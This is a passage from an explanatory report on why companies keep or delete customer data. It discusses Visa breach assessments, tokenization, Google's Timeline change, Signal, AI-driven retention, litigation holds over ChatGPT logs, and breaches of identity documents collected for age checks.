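The fixed amount ranges from about $2.50 to $7.00. Visa ignores fraud above $3,000 on any one account and caps the total according to the acquirer's yearly card sales.

Unlike a class-action settlement, the fixed part of the charge grows in proportion to the number of cards, up to the cap. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the fixed part adds 5 to 14 cents a year to the expected cost of each stored card number. The law firm BCLP's guide for merchants, *Reduce Potential Liability for Data Security Breaches*, says these assessments are often a merchant's largest financial liability after a breach.

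Sally Beauty, a beauty-supply chain, paid $14.29 million after its second breach in just over a year. It argued that the charge was an unlawful penalty, but the Texas court held in 2021 that the clause was enforceable. Landry's, which runs restaurants, hotels and casinos, faced about $20 million. Duncan puts the number of exposed cards at about 180,000, which would make the cost $111 a card, far more than any ordinary settlement. But Law360's *Paymentech, LLC et al v. Landry's Inc* describes millions of compromised accounts, and if there were two million, the cost would be $10 a card. Landry's and its bank settled in July 2023, after the court ruled for the bank.

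Deleting stored numbers would not have prevented the theft at Landry's, because the hackers' software copied card details while the company was processing payments.

Merchants think the arrangement is unfair. RILA, a retail trade association, argues in *Visa Double Dipping in Fraud Cases* (2021) that merchants already pay for fraud through the fee on every transaction, so banks recover the same loss twice. In 2009, researchers at two Federal Reserve banks heard similar complaints during 17 industry interviews, described in *The efficiency and integrity of payment card systems* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2012). One merchant told them that "the payment system is not our system". Other interviewees thought that sharing losses between the banks on both sides of a transaction had kept credit card fraud low.

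The rules also have gaps. According to JD Supra, Visa's recovery program applied only if a breach exposed the magnetic stripe data of at least 15,000 cards and led to $150,000 in fraud and expenses. It generally did not cover thefts from online shops. Contracts also vary. After a breach at the retailer Spec's, its payment processor withheld $6.2 million of the store's card revenue, but Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* explains that the contract's wording did not make Spec's liable for the assessments.

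A breached merchant has other obligations even if it avoids an assessment. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) requires it to report a suspected breach within three days. Visa can also require it to hire an approved forensic investigator within five business days.

### Whether merchants stopped storing card numbers

In 2007 the discount retailer TJX disclosed a theft of at least 45 million card numbers. Canadian investigators found that TJX had kept data for years longer than it should have, according to Chain Store Age's *NRF Proposes Change*.

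The card industry was partly responsible for such archives. In October 2007 David Hogan of the National Retail Federation asked the industry's standards council to stop making merchants store complete card numbers. Forrester's *Do you trust the merchants to protect your credit cards?* reports that some had to keep them for up to 18 months in case a customer disputed a purchase. The card companies answered that merchants did not always need the full number. American Banker's *Merchants Seek Changes on Account Data Storage* reports that Visa had told merchants that August they could store a shortened version, but advised them to consult their bank first. A merchant could therefore face a charge for losing numbers that its bank had told it to keep.

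Merchants can use tokens in place of card numbers. The Atlanta Fed's *The Current Tokenization Landscape in the United States* (2015) reports that the first tokens for merchants appeared in the mid-2000s and that the industry's security standard drove their adoption. A shop with a token gains almost nothing by keeping the card number, so the number's v in the keep-or-delete rule is close to zero, and an expected cost of a few cents is enough to justify deleting it. A purchase history has no comparable substitute because its value lies in its content.

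Tokens also reduce the yearly work of proving compliance. A large merchant has to satisfy more than 200 requirements, which assessors check with over 300 tests, according to Sudderth. A merchant that never handles card numbers can skip many of these requirements. It saves money on compliance every year, whether or not it is attacked, so the spread of tokens can't be attributed to breach liability alone.

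Chain Store Age reported in 2007 that fewer than half of the biggest American merchants appeared to comply with the standard. By June 2012, 97% of Visa's largest merchants did, according to Cheney and colleagues, although thieves had breached firms that auditors had certified. A compliant merchant may still store card numbers, because the standard permits storage with adequate protection.

Small merchants changed much less. The security company SecurityMetrics scanned the payment systems of businesses that signed up for its service and found unencrypted card data at nearly 71% of them in 2012, almost the same as a year earlier. American Banker's *Most Small Merchants Store Unencrypted Card Data* adds that the true share was probably higher. Many of these shops may not have known that their software was saving card numbers, in which case a contract could not have persuaded them to delete the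 data.

Tokens have spread quickly. Visa said in June 2024 that 29% of all its transactions used them. It also says that the tokenized share in its region covering Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 26% in 2023 to 70% in 2026. Digital Transactions' *Visa’s Payments Forum Notes a Digital ID Expansion* puts the tokenized share of Visa's digital transactions at nearly half. These figures include payments from phone wallets, so they don't show how many merchants deleted their old files of card numbers.

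Higher sales probably explain much of the recent growth in tokenization. Visa estimated that its tokens had brought businesses more than $40 billion in additional online sales, and that they had prevented $650 million of fraud in a year. Even if merchants kept only 5% of those sales as profit, the $2 billion would be about three times the fraud prevented. PYMNTS's *Retailers See Tokenization as Investment in Improving the Checkout Experience* reports that most of the 110 merchants and 100 payment companies surveyed in 2024 were concerned about fees. Visa and Mastercard both sell tokens, and Mastercard was a partner in the survey. Still, breach charges are a poor explanation for tokenization's growth in online payments, since Visa's recovery program generally did not cover online thefts.

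Thieves also appear to be taking fewer card numbers from retailers. Payment data was involved in 64% of retail breaches in Verizon's *2019 DBIR* (2019), an annual report on data breaches. More recently, cards fell from 37% to 25% of the data that attackers compromised in retail, according to ASIS International's coverage of another report. That report suggests that tighter controls by banks may be the cause. The United States also moved to chip cards in this period, which makes stolen magnetic stripe data less useful for counterfeiting. Visa encouraged the change by exempting acquirers from its recovery charges if their merchants installed enough chip terminals.

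Storing only tokens does not protect a web shop from an intruder who alters its checkout page to copy each card number as the customer types it. In Verizon's *Retail (NAICS 44-45)* (2023), 70% of the card breaches in retail began with a web application.

### Google's location history

For years Google kept location records on its servers for people who had turned on a setting called Location History. In December 2023 it announced that it would move these records, which it now calls Timeline, onto users' phones. It also shortened the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. Users can keep a backup on Google's servers, but Google encrypts it so that its own staff can't read it.

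Police demands are the most likely reason. Investigators had been using "geofence" warrants to identify every device that was near a place at a certain time. Google received 982 of these in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. To answer one, it had to search the histories of millions of people who had no connection to the crime. A Google employee told Forbes that the company made the change explicitly to end such searches. Once the histories were on phones, Google had no central database to search.

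Google also had reasons to worry about its reputation. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, critics feared that prosecutors would use location records against patients, and Google promised to delete records of visits to abortion clinics. Later that year it paid $391.5 million to 40 states that accused it of misleading users about location tracking, and in 2023 it paid California another $93 million. Together, the payments equaled about 0.16% of Alphabet's 2023 revenue. Breach liability seems to have played little part, since these cases were about deception and no theft of the location database had become public. Google also had a competitive motive because Apple promoted the iPhone as a private device, but how much this mattered is unknown.

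The change had a drawback for users. In March 2025 a technical fault at Google erased some people's Timeline records, and those without a backup lost years of history. Google gave up less data than it might seem, because other settings still let it collect location data when people use its services.

### Signal

Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit foundation, was designed to hold as little user data as possible. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded Signal's data on two phone numbers. Only one belonged to a Signal user, and the organization could supply only the time the user had created the account and the time it had last connected.

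This design limited what attackers could steal in a breach in August 2022. They broke into Twilio, which sent Signal's registration codes by text message, and could see the phone numbers or codes of about 1,900 users. They could try to take over those accounts by registering them on another phone, but they could not get anyone's past messages or contact list, because neither Signal nor Twilio had them. Users were exposed through their phone numbers, which Signal still required.

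Signal's founders chose this design to protect private conversation from governments and companies, before any court had made them pay for a breach. The design is also easier for an organization that sells no advertising. Signal relies mostly on donations, and in 2023 it expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025. It therefore shows that a large service can operate with very little data, but not that a company could do so and keep its advertising revenue.

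Even Signal's users want some of their data kept. In September 2025 the service introduced optional backups, which it can't read, and began charging $1.99 a month to store older photos and videos.

### After the attacks of October 2026

No major company appears to have announced that it would keep less customer data because of the October 2026 attacks. Five weeks is a short time to change a retention policy, and a company that did so might keep quiet, because an announcement would invite customers and lawyers to ask why it had kept the data until then. A breached company may also have to preserve the affected records for lawsuits. The lack of announcements is therefore weak evidence that companies are not deleting data, but it does suggest that few see a smaller database as something to advertise.

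### AI as a reason to keep data

Some companies have started collecting more data because of AI. Until March 2025, owners of certain Amazon Echo speakers could set the device to process their requests without sending recordings to Amazon. Amazon then removed the option, saying that its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot, Claude, whether it could train models on their conversations. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree, instead of 30 days. Anthropic said this would help it improve its models and detect misuse. Users can refuse, and they can still delete individual conversations, which Anthropic then leaves out of future training.

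A small gain from AI could outweigh the extra danger from AI-assisted attacks. Based on the attack data, these attacks add at most $0.10 a year to the expected cost of keeping one of the retailer's records, so training or personalization worth that much per record would offset this. The old records would be worth $0.13 instead of $0.03, and the retailer would keep them at a 2% chance of theft, but not at 4.4%. But few retailers know whether ten-year-old purchases improve a model, and the experiments with film ratings suggest that a small part of a person's history often works nearly as well as all of it.

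AI tools also create records that a company never planned to keep. *AI Security and Access Controls*, by the American law firm Brooks Kushman, warns that a company's data inventory may miss "shadow storage" in AI notebooks and in the memory of AI agents. The firm says that leading organizations now use short retention periods and automatic deletion for AI conversations, but doesn't say how many do.

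*How Artificial Intelligence Is Amplifying Data Breach Risks* (Ernst, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 managers in IT and sustainability, 23% of whom said that AI had made it harder to comply with data protection rules. Blancco, which sells data-erasure software and employs Ernst as its chief technology officer, sponsored the survey. The article doesn't give the wording of the questions. About 83% of respondents reported a breach in the previous 12 months, compared with the retailer's assumed 2% chance of losing its customer database, which suggests that the survey defined a breach very broadly.

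### Legal duties to keep data

For some records, the law makes the decision. The periods below are minimums that commonly apply, and many rules have exceptions.

| Rule | What the organization must keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| US money-laundering rules for banks | Name, address, birth date and identification number | 5 years after the account closes |
| EU money-laundering rules | Copies of the documents used to check a customer | 5 years after the relationship ends |
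| US federal income tax | Records that support a tax return | Usually 3 years, up to 7 in some cases |
| French accounting law | Invoices and other accounting records | 10 years |
| New York rules for doctors | Adult patients' records | 6 years |
| National Health Service guidance in England | Most adult hospital records | 8 years after the last treatment |

Under the five-year rules, a bank that loses 100,000 customers a year must hold at least half a million dormant records, however likely a theft becomes. These records are dangerous because they contain what an impostor needs to open an account. American rules let a bank reduce the danger by keeping a description of the identity document it checked instead of a copy. European law requires banks to keep copies, but also to delete them when the period ends unless another law requires them to be kept.

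Tax and health rules justify keeping less than firms sometimes assume. A tax inspector may need an invoice from five years ago but has no use for the customer's password or browsing history. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires providers to keep their privacy and security paperwork for six years, but state law usually sets how long they must keep patients' files.

### Lawsuits and the ChatGPT logs

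American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, even if their own policy says to delete it. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. A judge can punish a company for deliberately destroying evidence, but keeping too much rarely brings an immediate penalty, so cautious lawyers tend to preserve more.

The largest recent example involved ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days after a user deleted them. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, worried that users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT would erase the evidence.

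The order covered most personal accounts and many business customers, but not ChatGPT's Enterprise or Education versions. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its appeal in June. OpenAI stored the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. This made theft less likely, but the logs could still be stolen.

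In October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs, effective September 26. By that date OpenAI had been saving deleted conversations for about four and a half months. It had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the publishers had identified. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. This made the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the dispute available to a second group of organizations.

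Litigation can also give companies a reason to delete early. Brooks Kushman describes a case in which a New York judge held that a defendant's conversations with a public AI tool were not confidential the way talks with a lawyer are. A company that routinely deletes its staff's AI conversations after 30 days will have fewer to hand over, though it has to stop deleting them once it expects a lawsuit.

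### Identity documents for age checks

Laws that protect children online can make companies collect some of the most dangerous data they hold. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required age checks for pornography and some other harmful material. A platform can estimate a user's age from a photo of their face, but an adult the software mistakes for a child may have to show an identity document.

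In September 2025 an attacker got into a customer-service system run by an outside supplier for Discord, a chat service. Discord said the attacker might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. The attacker claimed a far larger number, which Discord denied. The breach also exposed some users' names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

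Discord needed to see each document only long enough to decide the appeal. If it had made the supplier erase the images then, the attacker could have reached only those in open cases. The law created the need to check ages but did not require Discord to keep an archive of passports. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect in December 2025, requires platforms to destroy information collected for an age check once they have used it.

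A company's promise to delete data is not enough by itself. Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated, told users it would delete the photos they sent to verify their identity. In July 2025, intruders took about 13,000 of these selfies and identity documents from an old storage system. Tea said it had kept the images to meet law enforcement requirements related to cyberbullying.

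### How much old data firms hold

Surveys suggest that companies have a lot of data they don't use, though nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell tools for managing or deleting it. In 2016 the storage company Veritas surveyed about 2,500 IT managers in 22 countries. On average, they estimated that 15% of their organization's data was critical to the business, 33% was redundant, obsolete or trivial, and 52% was "dark", meaning that nobody knew its value. These figures are guesses, and the last one covers data that the respondents had, by definition, not examined.

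Software scans avoid that problem. Varonis, a data security company, reported in 2018 that 54% of the data it scanned at 130 companies was stale, meaning no longer in everyday use. Companies that ask for such a scan may already suspect a problem, and stale data can include video, software and records that the law requires companies to keep. Neither figure measures how many people's records a thief could take.

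Dave Shackleford, a security consultant, lists common obstacles to deletion in TechTarget's *CISO's guide to data minimization*: old systems that can't apply a retention period, business managers who resist losing data, uncertainty about what regulators require, and files with no known owner. Only the managers' resistance has much to do with the value of the records. Taxa 4x35 and Deutsche Wohnen had old systems that couldn't apply retention periods, and ILVA had forgotten its archive.

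Promislow, Suliman and Arnold-Fyfe (2025), who handle breaches as lawyers at the Canadian firm Bennett Jones, write in *Data Spring Cleaning* that they "almost always find", when a client's information has been stolen, that the client had stored sensitive data far longer than it needed. Their examples include the social insurance numbers of every past employee going back decades. They note that the extra data leads to more letters and claims and gives experts more files to review. A former employee may also react more angrily than a current one, they write, having had no idea that the company still held the data.

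Promislow and colleagues have seen the files, so their observation is better evidence of excess than a manager's estimate. But they give no numbers, and they advise companies on data retention for a living. They also see only clients who have lost information. If nine in ten companies keep data too long, lawyers would find excess data in nearly every breach, even if it had no effect on who was attacked. Their observation therefore suggests that the habit is common, but it can't show that companies with less data suffer fewer thefts.

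The habit also limits how much data firms will delete in response to a higher chance of theft. A company that has forgotten its old records, or can't delete them without replacing its software, will do nothing as that chance rises until a breach, an inspection or an insurer's question makes someone look at them.
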